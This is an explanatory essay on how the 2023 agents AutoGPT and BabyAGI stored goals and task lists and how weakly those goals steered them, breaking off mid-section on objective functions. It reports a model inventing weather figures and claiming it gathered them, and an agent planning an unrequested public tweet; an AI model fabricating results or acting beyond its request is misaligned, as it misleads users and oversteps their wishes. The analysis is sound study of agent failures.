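# Written goals and task lists in AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and how far they steered the agents

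## What AutoGPT and BabyAGI were

AutoGPT and BabyAGI were two open-source programs released within days of each other in the spring of 2023. Each took a goal that a user had typed in plain English, passed it to a large language model (typically OpenAI's GPT-4, then a few weeks old), and called the model repeatedly so that the work could continue without a person writing every instruction. People called such programs "autonomous agents". Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh with a background in video games, wrote AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. Both programs relied on an existing AI model and added ordinary software around it, along with the new idea that a few lines of stored text could keep the model working toward a distant goal.

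### Models, prompts and memory

A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces a continuation of it. With a chatbot, a person types a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to type next. GPT-4 "normally just outputs words", as Kahn (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* It can compose an email, but other software has to send it.

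The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. A Packt handbook on AutoGPT explains that models "don't remember anything" and that only the frameworks running them can. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the chat software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Likewise, if a developer wants the model to pursue the same goal on its fiftieth call as on its first, something outside the model has to store the goal and put it back into the prompt.

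The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account in one call, and in 2023 it was small. AutoGPT's prompt, as copied in April 2023 in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (Tebbs, 2023), set a limit of about 4,000 words for "short term memory" and included an instruction to save anything important to files immediately. A long run produces far more text than that, so the developer needs a rule for choosing which parts the model sees again.

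Both programs could use a vector store for this. A vector store is a database that returns stored texts whose meaning is close to a query. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the query in the same way and returns the texts whose numbers are nearest. *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) compares the model's context to short-term memory and an external vector store to long-term memory. The analogy is useful, but the long-term memory is really a search engine over old outputs, and the model can't use anything the search fails to return for that call. A vector store was also often more than the job needed. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 overview from Latent Space, asks in a closing list of stray observations why everyone was using Pinecone, a commercial vector database, to store about ten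 things.

The scaffold is the ordinary program that does all this. It builds the prompts, carries out the model's commands if it can, and stores the outputs. Fast Company Middle East similarly described agents as a traditional software interface on the front of a language model. The scaffold runs an agent loop, in which it repeatedly calls the model and acts on the reply. Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* treats this self-directed loop as the main difference between an agent and a bare language model.

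### Who wrote them, and when

Nakajima's program came first, though under another name. In March 2023 people were trying out ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder", having it generate business ideas, write plans and draft marketing copy, in a craze called HustleGPT. Nakajima told Kahn that he thought he could automate the entire process and have GPT-4 run a company by itself. He built a prototype and posted it on Twitter on 28 March as a "task-driven autonomous agent".

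He also published a write-up in the form of a research paper, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. Its abstract describes a system that completes tasks, generates new ones from the results and reorders them. According to a note at the top, GPT-4 wrote the article from the code. The abstract's claim that the system can handle a wide range of tasks is therefore best read as a description of the design, not a finding about how well it worked.

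A friend who saw the Twitter post called the idea "babyAGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Nakajima did not mean the name to claim that he had built one. According to Kahn, Nakajima realised only then that the program would do better as a general agent for working through tasks than as an automated founder.

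Richards put AutoGPT (at first "Auto-GPT") on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. He had studied game development at Edinburgh Napier University, according to AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*, and had made a gravity simulation and a virtual-reality game. In his first demonstration, also about business, the program played an AI whose sole goal was to increase the user's net worth. On 1 April he announced that AutoGPT could now write and run its own Python code. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that this allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve".

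Nakajima then cut down his prototype and released it as BabyAGI. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as created at 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was still the afternoon of 2 April in Seattle, so sources give two release dates. The script was 140 lines long, with 105 lines of code and the rest comments and blanks. AutoGPT was much larger. Latent Space put it at 7,300 lines about two weeks after release, with functions for copying code repositories, starting other agents, speaking aloud, posting tweets and generating images.

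AutoGPT and BabyAGI also differed in what they could do. Kahn noted that Nakajima's original version of BabyAGI "didn't actually execute its responses". When it "executed" a task, the scaffold sent the task to the model and saved the text it returned as the result. The developers of LangChain, a software library for linking prompts together, rebuilt BabyAGI from their own components. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* introduces it as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

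The guide's sample run shows the model pretending to carry out tasks. The objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco for that day. The model had no access to weather data and made up its replies, which were fluent and on topic. For one task, it said it had gathered the forecast, with temperatures from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. For the next, it gave the expected range as 60 to 70.

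Other developers soon attached tools to BabyAGI. LangChain's *Autonomous Agents* lists a second version that hands each task to an agent with tools, "allowing it to actually take actions", and LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a page for JavaScript programmers, has a warning that the version without tools produces a task list but no concrete results. Stories of BabyAGI failing therefore don't always show that the model strayed from its objective, because the original script could not reach a goal that required something to happen outside the program.

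Almost from the start, AutoGPT could search the web, read pages and write files. By default, it stopped after each action until the user typed an approval. Users could switch that check off with a "continuous mode". *Auto-GPT*, an early README (a project's introductory page), advised against using this mode, warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

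The names AutoGPT and BabyAGI now refer to different software from the 2023 programs, whose failures people still cite. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024, and his later package page, *BabyAGI*, describes an experimental framework in which an agent builds and stores its own functions. In the same month, AutoGPT's maintainers moved the original program into a folder called "classic", according to a mirror of the repository, *AutoGPT*.

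### What people expected

By mid-April AutoGPT was the top trending item on both GitHub and Twitter, according to Latent Space. It passed 100,000 GitHub stars on 21 April, when BabyAGI had about 12,000, according to *Agents on the Brain*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Chen, also writing for Sequoia, noted that AutoGPT had overtaken PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models. Users star a project to bookmark it, so these counts measure curiosity. They are weak evidence of how many people ran the programs and no evidence of whether the runs succeeded.

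Some of the expectation came from the developers. Their README for *Auto-GPT* promised a program that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set", although further down it called the program "just an experiment" and asked anyone who got it to work in a complex business setting to share the results. A Latent Space overview called autonomous agents the next "killer app" after ChatGPT and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had described AutoGPTs as the "next frontier of prompt engineering". The overview was more cautious about timing. It placed agents in 2023 roughly where self-driving cars had been in 2015, and noted that researchers had singled out planning as a weakness of GPT-4.

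Others worried about what the agents might do. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn he could easily imagine situations where such systems "would be difficult to control", but he thought the most immediate risk was an accidental bill from OpenAI, which charged for every call. Some people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) went much further. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an essay from the same month, foresaw a contest of "good bots and bad bots" that might end up requiring very strong global monitoring.

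Much of the excitement rested on the assumption that an agent given a useful goal would achieve it, and at least some of the alarm rested on the same assumption about harmful goals. In both cases, people expected the sentence the user typed to strongly steer what the agent did.

People who used the programs were less impressed. *Hype grows over "autonomous" AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023) described what they did as "right now, not very much", because they needed so much human help. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both for a couple of weeks and found no practical use in which they did a good job. Nine days after the first agents appeared, a source told Fast Company Middle East that they "get confused" and cannot tell that they are repeating themselves.

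### One had a task list, the other a plan

Commentators often conflated the two designs. Kahn called BabyAGI one version of "AutoGPT", as if that were a category, and Tom's Hardware defined an autonomous agent as a program that takes one or more objectives and "develops its own task list". That definition fits BabyAGI but is misleading for AutoGPT, and the difference helps explain how each went wrong.

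Both programs had a goal field, which stored a text stating what the user wanted. In BabyAGI it was a single objective. In AutoGPT it was a numbered list under the heading GOALS, which the scaffold kept in a settings file. Tebbs's copy has three entries, the first of them "Increase net worth", while a developer's copy in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* has only one, to write a short story about flowers. BabyAGI also had a task list, a queue of pending tasks that the scaffold kept between calls. After each completed task, the model added to the queue and reordered it. A task stayed there until its turn came or a later rewrite changed it. AutoGPT's published prompt had no such queue. It specified a fixed reply format, which Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, breaks down into thoughts, reasoning, plan, criticism, a line to speak and an action. The model wrote the plan again in each reply,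 so a step carried over only if the model took it up again.

Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* also contrasts the two, saying that AutoGPT plans each step individually while BabyAGI plans a whole sequence and then acts on it. This is closer to how they worked, but BabyAGI's plan was less fixed than that suggests, because the sequence could be revised after every task.

Both designs had a long-term objective, which LangChain's developers, who had reimplemented parts of both projects, considered their main novelty. Richards and Nakajima were each counting on a goal in plain words, stored outside the model and sent to it repeatedly, to keep a long run on task. This effect can be called steering, meaning how much the agent's behavior would change if someone altered or deleted the goal text and left everything else alone. A goal can be present in every prompt and still steer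 very little. Users soon reported agents that repeated themselves, piled up tasks or wandered away from what they had been asked to do, which raised the question of how far a written goal steers an agent.

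## How BabyAGI used its objective and task list

BabyAGI's scaffold copied the objective into every prompt, so missing goal text can't have been the reason a run went wrong. This makes BabyAGI a useful program to start with, because we can examine what happens when the model always has the goal in its prompt and the agent still doesn't reach it.

LangChain's developers rebuilt BabyAGI, and their version is the easiest to follow. Their guide includes the three prompts, the loop that connects them and the output of a real run. Readers can check it against the README in an April 2023 copy of BabyAGI, where Nakajima lists the steps of his loop and the inputs to each function.

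### One cycle of the loop

The user provides an objective and a first task. In LangChain's version the first task is "Make a todo list" unless the user changes it. The scaffold puts that task on the task list and starts the agent loop. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The scaffold takes the task at the front of the list. The task leaves the list at this point, before the model has done anything about it.
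2. The scaffold sends the model an execution prompt, which contains the objective, the task and the names of up to five earlier tasks. Whatever the model writes back counts as the result.
3. The scaffold saves the result in the vector store and attaches the task's name to it.
4. The scaffold sends a creation prompt, which contains the objective, the new result, the name of the task that produced it and the names of the tasks still waiting. The model replies with new tasks, and the scaffold adds them to the back of the list.
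5. The scaffold sends a prioritisation prompt, which contains the objective and the name of every task now on the list. The model writes the list out again in a new order, and the scaffold replaces the old list with the model's version.

BabyAGI calls the model three times per cycle and includes the objective each time.

The objective has a slightly different role in each of the three prompts, but it is always background to a smaller job. The execution prompt begins "You are an AI who performs one task based on the following objective". The creation prompt is a request for new tasks "with the following objective" that don't overlap with the waiting ones. The prioritisation prompt includes the line "Consider the ultimate objective of your team", along with instructions to tidy the formatting, reorder the tasks and not remove any. The scaffold never prompts the model to check whether it has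 reached the objective.

Nakajima's README closely matches LangChain's account of the steps and their inputs. It describes an "infinite loop" that pulls the first task, executes it, stores the result, creates new tasks and reorders the list. The execution function takes the objective and the task, and the creation function takes the objective, the last result, the task description and the current list. The prioritisation function takes only the ID of the current task, but the README describes the reordering as dependent on the objective, so the function presumably reads the objective from elsewhere in the script. The README doesn't quote the prompts, so it can't confirm their exact wording. It also doesn't mention a cap on the number of cycles, which LangChain added as an option.

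### What the model could see of its earlier work

BabyAGI's memory was narrower than most descriptions suggest. The scaffold stored the text of each result in a searchable vector store, with the task's name as a label. Before executing a task, it searched this text using the objective as the query, then gave the model only the names of the matching tasks, not their results.

In LangChain's code, the results of earlier tasks only determine which task names are retrieved, so the model receives those names without the results. Published descriptions of the database could lead a reader to think that the model builds on earlier results. Belcic and Stryker write in *What is BabyAGI?*, an explainer for IBM, that the database records task results "as embeddings used for context retrieval" (embeddings are the vector store's lists of numbers). Nakajima's README similarly describes the database as storing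 and retrieving task results for context.

The one exception is the creation prompt, which contains the full text of the latest result. The model can pass on a finding from that result by writing it into the name of a new task. Otherwise the finding stays in the database and no later prompt includes it.

The scaffold always uses the objective as its search query, so the current task has no effect on which names the model gets. A task about rainfall won't bring up earlier work on rainfall unless that work is among the five results closest to the objective. In a long run, the search could keep returning the same few names and leave out everything else the agent had done.

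This also makes repetition more likely. The creation prompt includes an instruction not to duplicate waiting tasks, but the only finished task it shows is the one the agent has just completed. The model may well propose a task again if the agent finished it five cycles ago.

In an interview in Arize's *What Is BabyAGI?*, Nakajima said that the program retrieved relevant past tasks when creating new ones to try to reduce repetition, a problem he called "absolutely not solved". LangChain's version puts the names of past tasks in the prompt for executing tasks, not the one for creating them. Nakajima may have been describing a different version of the script, or speaking loosely.

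### Why the list could grow without end

BabyAGI had no step to check whether it had met its goal and, if so, end the run. In LangChain's notebook, the user can set a maximum number of cycles, and a comment beside the setting reads "If None, will keep on going forever".

According to LangChain's documentation for JavaScript programmers, the three steps repeat until the program reaches the maximum number of cycles or the task list is empty. The Python code doesn't stop when the list is empty. If there is no cap, the loop keeps running without calling the model. A later packaged version of the code from LangChain still has the cap as its only exit. An empty list would be a poor test of completion, since the agent could run out of tasks before meeting the goal or meet the goal with tasks still waiting.

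The list was also unlikely to become empty. The creation prompt always asks for new tasks and gives the model no way to reply that none are needed. The scaffold turns every non-blank line of the reply into a task, so if the model had replied "No further tasks are necessary", that sentence would have been added to the queue.

The prompt for BabyAGI's prioritisation step includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks". The scaffold replaces the whole list with whatever the model writes, so any task the model skips is lost. The instruction guards against accidental losses, but it also means the model isn't supposed to remove tasks that have become pointless.

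The arithmetic is simple. Suppose there are *L* tasks on the list after *t* cycles, and that the model adds *k* new tasks in each cycle. Each cycle removes one task and adds *k*, so the length changes by *k* − 1:

*L*(*t* + 1) = *L*(*t*) + *k* − 1

If the list starts with one task and *k* is constant, this gives *L*(*t*) = 1 + (*k* − 1)*t*. The list stays the same length if the model adds exactly one task per cycle, and grows in every cycle if it adds two or more. This growth, in which the agent adds tasks faster than it completes them, is task proliferation. Because the request in the prompt is for "new tasks", in the plural, one would expect a reply with at least two.

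The scaffold adds new tasks at the back of the list, so a growing list doesn't by itself delay the tasks already on it. If the order never changed, the third task in line would run in the third cycle, however many were added behind it. Tasks are delayed when the model reorders the list. If a task has *a* others ahead of it, and the model places *m* more in front of it during a cycle, then *a* changes by *m* − 1. If the model puts at least one more task ahead of it in every cycle, the agent never gets to it.

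Nakajima's March write-up, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, warned of this before he released BabyAGI. Its list of risks includes "system overload", which would occur if the system generated tasks faster than it completed them, followed by the risk that GPT-4 might misjudge priorities and neglect essential tasks. GPT-4 wrote the article from the code, but I would not take these warnings as strong evidence that it had diagnosed the program in advance. The article covers such a broad range of risks, including data privacy and the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, that some of its warnings were likely to come true.

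It isn't clear that the article's remedies would have helped. One was to run tasks in parallel, but the list would then grow several times as fast if the program still requested *k* new tasks after each one. The article also suggested interim milestones for monitoring progress, which is closer to what was missing.

### The weather report run

LangChain's sample run, the San Francisco weather report, shows the arithmetic at work. The developers capped it at three cycles, and the scaffold printed the list at the start of each one:

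| Cycle | Tasks on the list | Tasks ahead of writing the report | Task taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Report task not yet on the list | Make a todo list |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | Gather data on the expected temperature range |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | Check the current weather conditions |

In the first cycle, the model produced a reasonable four-step plan: check the temperature range, gather temperature data, analyse the data and create a report, then publish it. The scaffold treated this plan only as the result of a task called "Make a todo list" and passed it to the creation prompt. The model then wrote five tasks that partly overlapped with the plan. If the scaffold had followed the plan instead, the agent would have written the report at the third step.

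In the second cycle, the model "gathered" the temperature range and then added five more tasks, which were to calculate the average temperature, determine the chance of precipitation, identify weather warnings, research historical patterns and compare the expected range with the historical average. The four tasks already waiting stayed on the list. The model added five tasks in each of the two cycles with a printed list, and the length after *t* cycles was 1 + 4*t*. At that rate there would have been 13 tasks after the third cycle and 41 after the tenth, though two cycles are very little to extrapolate from.

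Reordering the task list delayed the report more than adding tasks did. Once the agent had taken the temperature task, "Analyze the data and create a weather report" was second in line. The model then moved it to eighth, behind all five new tasks and the task of checking current conditions, which had previously come after the report. If the scaffold had kept the old order from then on, the agent would have started the report in the fourth cycle.

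No single one of these decisions is clearly a mistake. A weather report should be written after the data is collected, and the chance of rain is data it might use. Every task on the list is about San Francisco's weather. The model kept adding preparatory tasks that fit the objective, and no step in the loop weighed more preparation against finishing the report.

The list probably couldn't have grown to 41 tasks in this version, because LangChain's software for connecting to OpenAI's models limited each reply to 256 tokens by default. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The nine-task list comes to roughly 130 tokens, so a reply would hit the limit at around 18 tasks, which this run would have passed in its fifth cycle. The scaffold would then have kept the part of the list that fitted and lost the rest. The last two tasks in the final printed list were to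 write the report and to publish it. On this rough estimate, a longer run might have deleted the only tasks that would have met the objective, despite the instruction not to remove any. The limit wasn't part of BabyAGI's design, and a developer could raise it.

### Which effects came from the code and which from the model

The model in this run was probably not GPT-4. The notebook doesn't specify a model, and LangChain's default at the time was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model with about half of GPT-4's context window. The run is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-4 would have written or ordered the tasks, but the agent would have lacked a completion test with any model.

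Both the code and the model made the list grow. The code requested new tasks in every cycle and discouraged the model from removing old ones, but the model added five at a time. With the same prompts, a model that added one task per cycle would have kept the list short. The model's ordering of the tasks also delayed the report, though the code let it reorder the list after every task.

The model invented the weather data, though it could have replied that it couldn't get a forecast. In the third cycle, it even attributed its figures to "the data I have gathered". The code contributed by sending a data-gathering task to a model that couldn't gather data, and by accepting any reply as the task's result.

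The contradiction between the two temperature ranges, 55 to 68 degrees and then 60 to 70, has a different cause. When the model wrote the second range, its prompt contained the names of earlier tasks but not the figures from the first reply, so it had no earlier range to match. Randomness is an unlikely explanation, since LangChain's developers had set the model's sampling randomness to zero. If the scaffold had included the earlier result, the model would probably have repeated 55 to 68, though those figures would still have been made up.

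Adding tools addresses the invented forecast more directly than the contradiction. LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* uses the same retrieval function, which returns only task names. An agent with a search tool could find a real forecast in one cycle and still not have it in the prompt when it wrote the report, so it would have to look the forecast up again.

### A run with an unrelated first task

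An earlier draft of the notebook contains a second run that is more informative about steering. In LangChain's *Harrison/docs agents*, a code change that replaced this draft, the objective is "Interstellar Travel" and the first task is "brush my teeth". The run is a crude test of what happens when the objective and the task conflict, though the developers may have meant it as a joke.

The model replied that the task did not align with the objective and requested one related to interstellar travel. It then created six tasks, on subjects such as the cost of a spacecraft, navigation and radiation, and none was about teeth. This suggests that the objective strongly influenced the subject of the work. However, this single run can't show how large the effect was, because nobody repeated it with the objective changed or deleted. The model's reply also mentioned interstellar travel, and the scaffold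 fed that reply into the creation prompt, which would have pushed the new tasks in the same direction.

The objective had no comparable effect on whether the work got done. The list grew from 1 task to 6 and then to 11, as the model added six tasks per cycle and the agent removed one. When asked to investigate the cost of a spacecraft, the model described how it would do so but gave no figure. The scaffold stored this as the result and moved on, just as it had stored the refusal to brush teeth, and from then on both tasks could appear in a prompt as "previously completed". BabyAGI didn't check whether individual tasks or the overall goal had been achieved. The objective "Interstellar Travel" named a subject rather than an outcome, so even a careful person couldn't have said when the agent was finished.

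The third task in this run was to design a navigation system. The model began by listing previously completed tasks to take into account, including protecting travellers from extreme gravitational forces and helping them survive in extreme environments. The agent had done neither in this run. The model may have invented them, as it did the temperatures, but it is at least as likely that they were left in the database from an earlier run. The notebook reuses any existing database with the same name without clearing it. The model also listed five items, which is the maximum number of names that the search returns.

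The weather run may have had the same problem. LangChain's raw notebook file numbers each block of code in the order the developers ran it. They created the vector store at number 72 and made the published run at number 141, which leaves plenty of room for trial runs in between. If they did make trial runs, task names from those earlier runs could have taken up some of the five places in the prompt. The prompt would still have included the objective.

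## How AutoGPT used its list of goals

AutoGPT's scaffold had no task list, so the model had to make the plan, keep track of which steps were finished and decide when to stop. As with BabyAGI, the goals were in the prompt every time the model chose what to do next. But they were a small part of the prompt, which also contained about twenty commands, a set of rules and, after the first turn, a record of the agent's work.

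Copies of the code from spring 2023, before version 0.3.0, show how the scaffold assembled each prompt. They differ in places because the program was changing quickly. The release notes *Auto-GPT v0.3.0*, from Significant-Gravitas, the account that publishes AutoGPT, mention 275 pull requests (proposed code changes) in just over a week.

### The parts of the prompt

When a user started AutoGPT, the scaffold requested a name for the agent, a role and some goals. It saved all three in a settings file called ai_settings.yaml and offered to reuse them the next time. It then built a block of text with these parts, in this order:

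- the agent's name and role, followed by an instruction to make decisions without seeking the user's help
- the numbered list headed GOALS
- constraints, including the limit on short-term memory and "No user assistance"
- the commands the model could use, such as searching the web, writing a file or sending a tweet
- resources, such as internet access and helper agents
- instructions for self-evaluation
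- the reply format

The model had to reply in JSON, a standard format for labelled fields that programs can read. The fields for its thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism were mainly for the model and the user. The scaffold acted only on the last field, which held a single command.

Nothing in the prompt showed how the goals related to each other. The three goals in Tebbs's copy are to increase net worth, "Grow Twitter Account" and "Develop and manage multiple businesses autonomously", in that order. The numbering could have meant their order of importance, the order to work on them in, or nothing. None of them has an end point, so the model could never have been clearly right to declare them finished.

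The four self-evaluation instructions didn't mention the goals. The model had to review its actions, criticise its "big-picture behavior", reflect on past decisions and use as few steps as possible. An earlier draft, written for a business agent called "Entrepreneur-GTP", included an instruction to review the growth of the agent's net worth, which was its goal. The general-purpose version had no equivalent, so a model could follow all four instructions without comparing its work with what the user had asked for.

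In a still earlier draft, the goal was part of the first entry in the agent's long-term memory. The command list included deleting and overwriting entries, so the model could in principle have rewritten its own goal. This was not possible in the spring code, because the scaffold built the block of text containing the goal when the program started and reused it on every turn, and no command changed it.

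### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the agent loop went as follows:

1. The scaffold assembled the prompt from the fixed block of text, the date and time, some retrieved memories and the most recent messages. It ended with the instruction "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above".
2. The model replied with its thoughts and one command.
3. The scaffold printed both and waited for the user. Typing "y" approved the command, "y -5" approved five commands in a row, and "n" ended the run. The scaffold treated any other text as feedback. In continuous mode it skipped this step.
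4. The scaffold ran the command. If the user had typed feedback, it dropped the command and recorded the feedback as the result.
5. The scaffold saved the reply, the result and the user's input to memory, added the result to the message history and began again.

In these copies, the main loop used GPT-3.5 for step 2 unless the user changed the settings. GPT-3.5 was older and cheaper than GPT-4, although the README for *Auto-GPT* called the program "An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment". Version 0.4.4 made GPT-4 the default for choosing commands "once again", according to Significant-Gravitas' *Releases*. A report of AutoGPT failing in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4 unless the user noted which model was running.

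The scaffold, rather than the model, may have caused some repeated actions. In one copy of the code, if the scaffold couldn't read a reply as JSON, it kept the command from the previous turn. In continuous mode, it would then run that command again.

### What the scaffold kept and what it cut

The scaffold set a default limit of 4,000 tokens for the prompt and the reply together, and reserved 1,000 of them for the reply. When the material didn't fit, it cut some parts of the prompt and left others alone:

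| Order in the prompt | Content | What the scaffold could cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name, role, goals, rules and commands | Nothing |
| 2 | Date and time | Nothing |
| 3 | Up to ten retrieved memories | Any of them, until parts 1 to 3 came to 2,500 tokens or fewer |
| 4 | Recent messages | The oldest, until the whole prompt came to 3,000 tokens or fewer |
| 5 | Closing instruction | Nothing |

The goals could not drop out of the main loop's prompt. If a user had written goals so long that the first part of the prompt exceeded 2,500 tokens by itself, the program would have frozen in an endless loop meant to remove memories, without shortening the goals.

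AutoGPT protected the record of recent work much less. If the retrieved memories filled their allotted space, only 500 tokens remained for recent messages and the closing instruction. A typical reply in AutoGPT's format takes roughly 250 to 300 tokens, so only about one full turn fitted. When AutoGPT retrieved fewer memories, more of the history fitted.

A long result could keep the whole message history out of the prompt. The scaffold added messages starting from the newest and stopped at the first one that didn't fit. The fixed text was roughly 900 tokens long, so even with no memories, a result of more than about 2,000 tokens (some 1,500 words) was too long to include. If the agent opened a file of that length, the next prompt would contain no recent messages, not even the request to open the file. Unless the memory search returned something from an earlier turn, the model would have its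 goals and almost nothing else, much as on the first turn, and might well choose the same first step again. The constraints made this more likely because they included an instruction to save important information to files, which the agent would later have to open.

AutoGPT searched its memory using the text of its last nine messages, rather than the objective as BabyAGI did. AutoGPT's method was better suited to recalling work related to the current step. However, if the agent had strayed onto a side topic, the search would tend to return more about it, and the goals had no direct influence on the results.

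The search would often have returned turns already in the prompt, since they were the closest match to the recent messages. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer who had reconstructed the loop noticed that each reply seemed to go into the prompt twice. The duplicates took up space that could have held older work, and they gave the model two copies of its latest thoughts but one copy of the goals. Significant-Gravitas's release notes list a fix that added memories only when the context window was full. The same release introduced a running summary of earlier interactions, "to better keep the AI on track".

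According to a comment in the code, AutoGPT's developers put an instruction at the end of the prompt because the memories and messages before it could "distract the AI" and make it forget to find its next task. This instruction reminded the model to choose a command and reply in the right format, but it didn't mention the goals.

Chat models receive each message with a label for its role. Developers normally use "system" for their own instructions and "user" for what a person types. AutoGPT's scaffold labeled both the goals and the results of commands as "system", and those results could include text from a web page. The labels therefore didn't help the model distinguish the user's goals from text the agent had just read.

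AutoGPT left the goals out of some calls to a model. The command for starting a helper agent opened a separate conversation, by default with GPT-3.5, and AutoGPT sent it only an introduction and a prompt that the main model had written. When the agent read a web page, the main model supplied a question to guide the reading. In both cases, the goals could influence the work only through what the main model wrote.

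### The plan field and the shutdown command

The README describes the program as chaining together a model's "thoughts". The message history linked these thoughts by letting the model see its previous plan when it wrote the next one. If the reply containing that plan no longer fitted in the prompt, the model had to plan again from the goals and whatever memories the search returned.

AutoGPT's scaffold did not record which steps were complete. It printed the plan for the user but never compared it with the commands that followed. The model could drop a step, repeat one or describe unfinished work as done, and the program would carry on. BabyAGI at least removed a task from its list once the model had replied, even if the reply was useless. In AutoGPT, the only evidence of progress was in the old messages, the memories and any files the agent had written.

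This kept AutoGPT from accumulating a long queue of stale tasks and let the model abandon a bad plan in a single reply.

The model also decided when the work was finished. It ended a run with the "task_complete" command, which took a reason as its argument. AutoGPT's scaffold printed the reason and quit without testing whether the work was complete, for example by checking that a requested file existed or asking a second model whether the result met the goals. A model that misjudged its progress could therefore stop too early or keep going after it had finished. BabyAGI had no equivalent command.

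In the default mode, the user had to approve the model's shutdown command like any other, and could type feedback instead to keep the agent working. Continuous mode had no limit on the number of turns unless the user set one. Without a limit, a run ended only when the model issued the shutdown command, the program failed or someone interrupted it. The model could also choose "do_nothing", in which case the scaffold returned "No action performed" and started another turn. Developers removed the "do_nothing" command in version 0.3.0.

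### A short story about flowers

*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* uses an example with a much simpler goal than running businesses. An agent called Story-GPT, whose role was to write stories, had the single goal "write a short story about flowers". The developer ran the reconstructed prompt through GPT-4 by hand, so the responses are not logs from the program. The developer also kept the earlier messages in order and left out retrieved memories, seeing no need for them, so the model received a cleaner prompt than AutoGPT would have given it.

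The model's first reply contained a seven-step plan:

1. Research types of flowers and their meanings.
2. Generate some story ideas.
3. Choose the best idea and outline it.
4. Write a first draft and save it to a file.
5. Review and edit the story.
6. Generate a cover image and save it.
7. Send the story and image to the user in a tweet.

AutoGPT's first command was a web search for "types of flowers and their meanings". The model could instead have used its first command to write the story, since the command for writing a file included the text to put in it, and its second to shut the program down. The self-evaluation section included an instruction to use the fewest steps possible.

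The research is defensible, because a careful writer might look up what flowers symbolise. The image and the tweet are harder to justify, because the user had asked for neither and a public tweet isn't a way to deliver a story to one person. The agent most likely planned them because its command list included "generate_image" and "send_tweet". The tweet command accepted only text, so the agent couldn't have tweeted the image. Someone could test this explanation by removing the two commands, leaving the goal unchanged and checking whether those steps disappeared from the plan, but the developer didn't post such a comparison.

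The plan carried over well from turn to turn. In its second reply, the model dropped the research step and repeated the other six almost word for word, although the scaffold could not have made it do so. But the image and tweet carried over too. In the criticism field, the model warned itself about plagiarism and clichés in the first reply and about generating too many ideas in the second, but it didn't question whether the user wanted an image or a tweet in any of the posted replies.

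For the second step, the model started a helper agent to come up with ideas. The helper's prompt didn't include the flower meanings the model had just found, so the helper couldn't use them. The developer fixed this by adding a field for passing on earlier results, then questioned why AutoGPT needed helpers, since the main model could have made the same decisions.

When the model had to choose a story idea, it had eight, each with a rating and an explanation. It wrote a short program to find the highest rating, although it already had the ratings and only one idea, about a botanist and a rare orchid, had a 5. According to the developer, the command it chose would only have had another model guess the program's output. Sometimes the model chose to do nothing at this point instead. The plan still had six steps, because the model had split choosing and outlining into separate steps, and it hadn't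 yet written any of the story.

The goal clearly had some effect, since every idea was about flowers, but it's difficult to say how much. The role already specified stories, so deleting the goal would probably have removed the flowers but not the fiction. After the first turn, the model's plan also contained the phrase "based on flowers", so deleting the goal then would probably not have changed the subject while the plan remained in the prompt.

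### How the user steered the agent

In the default mode, a person also steered the agent. A user watching the flower run could have typed "just write the story" after the first reply. The scaffold would then have dropped the web search and put that sentence near the end of the next prompt, much closer to the reply than the original goal was. In one copy of the code, the feedback replaced the closing instruction, so it came last in the prompt. The feedback also went into the agent's memory, where a later search could find it.

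Users could steer AutoGPT without typing any feedback, simply by choosing when to stop it. Someone who approved the first six steps of the flower plan and quit before the tweet would have had a story, a cover image and no record of an unwanted public post. The agent would then look better at following its goal than it was. Users could also make it look worse by typing vague or changing comments that pulled it away from a goal it was otherwise pursuing.

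A successful run with approvals is weak evidence that the written goals kept the agent on course, unless the user published what they typed and which commands they refused. Continuous mode gives clearer evidence because, after the run starts, the user can only interrupt it.

Version 0.3.0 made it even harder to tell whether the user or the model was steering the agent. Users could now press a key to have the model give feedback on its own plan. They could also type a single request, such as "make pong", and have AutoGPT generate the initial prompt, including the goals. Because these goals were a model's interpretation of the request, an agent could follow them closely and still build the wrong game if the model had misinterpreted what the user wanted.

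## Competing accounts of what a written goal does

In both programs, the user's goal reached the model as a few words in a prompt. Some people in 2023 treated those words as the agent's goal, much as checkmate is the goal of a chess program. Others doubted that words in a prompt could give an agent a goal in that sense. Still others thought they could, but that the models of the time were too weak to pursue it. These views lead to different expectations about how a stronger model would behave in the same loop.

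### A score and a sentence

An objective function is a mathematical rule that gives each outcome a number. A program can use one to choose what to do. It predicts the possible outcomes of each action, scores them and takes the action with the highest expected score. If *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, and *U*(*s*) is the score of that outcome, the program picks the *a* that maximises

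Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*.

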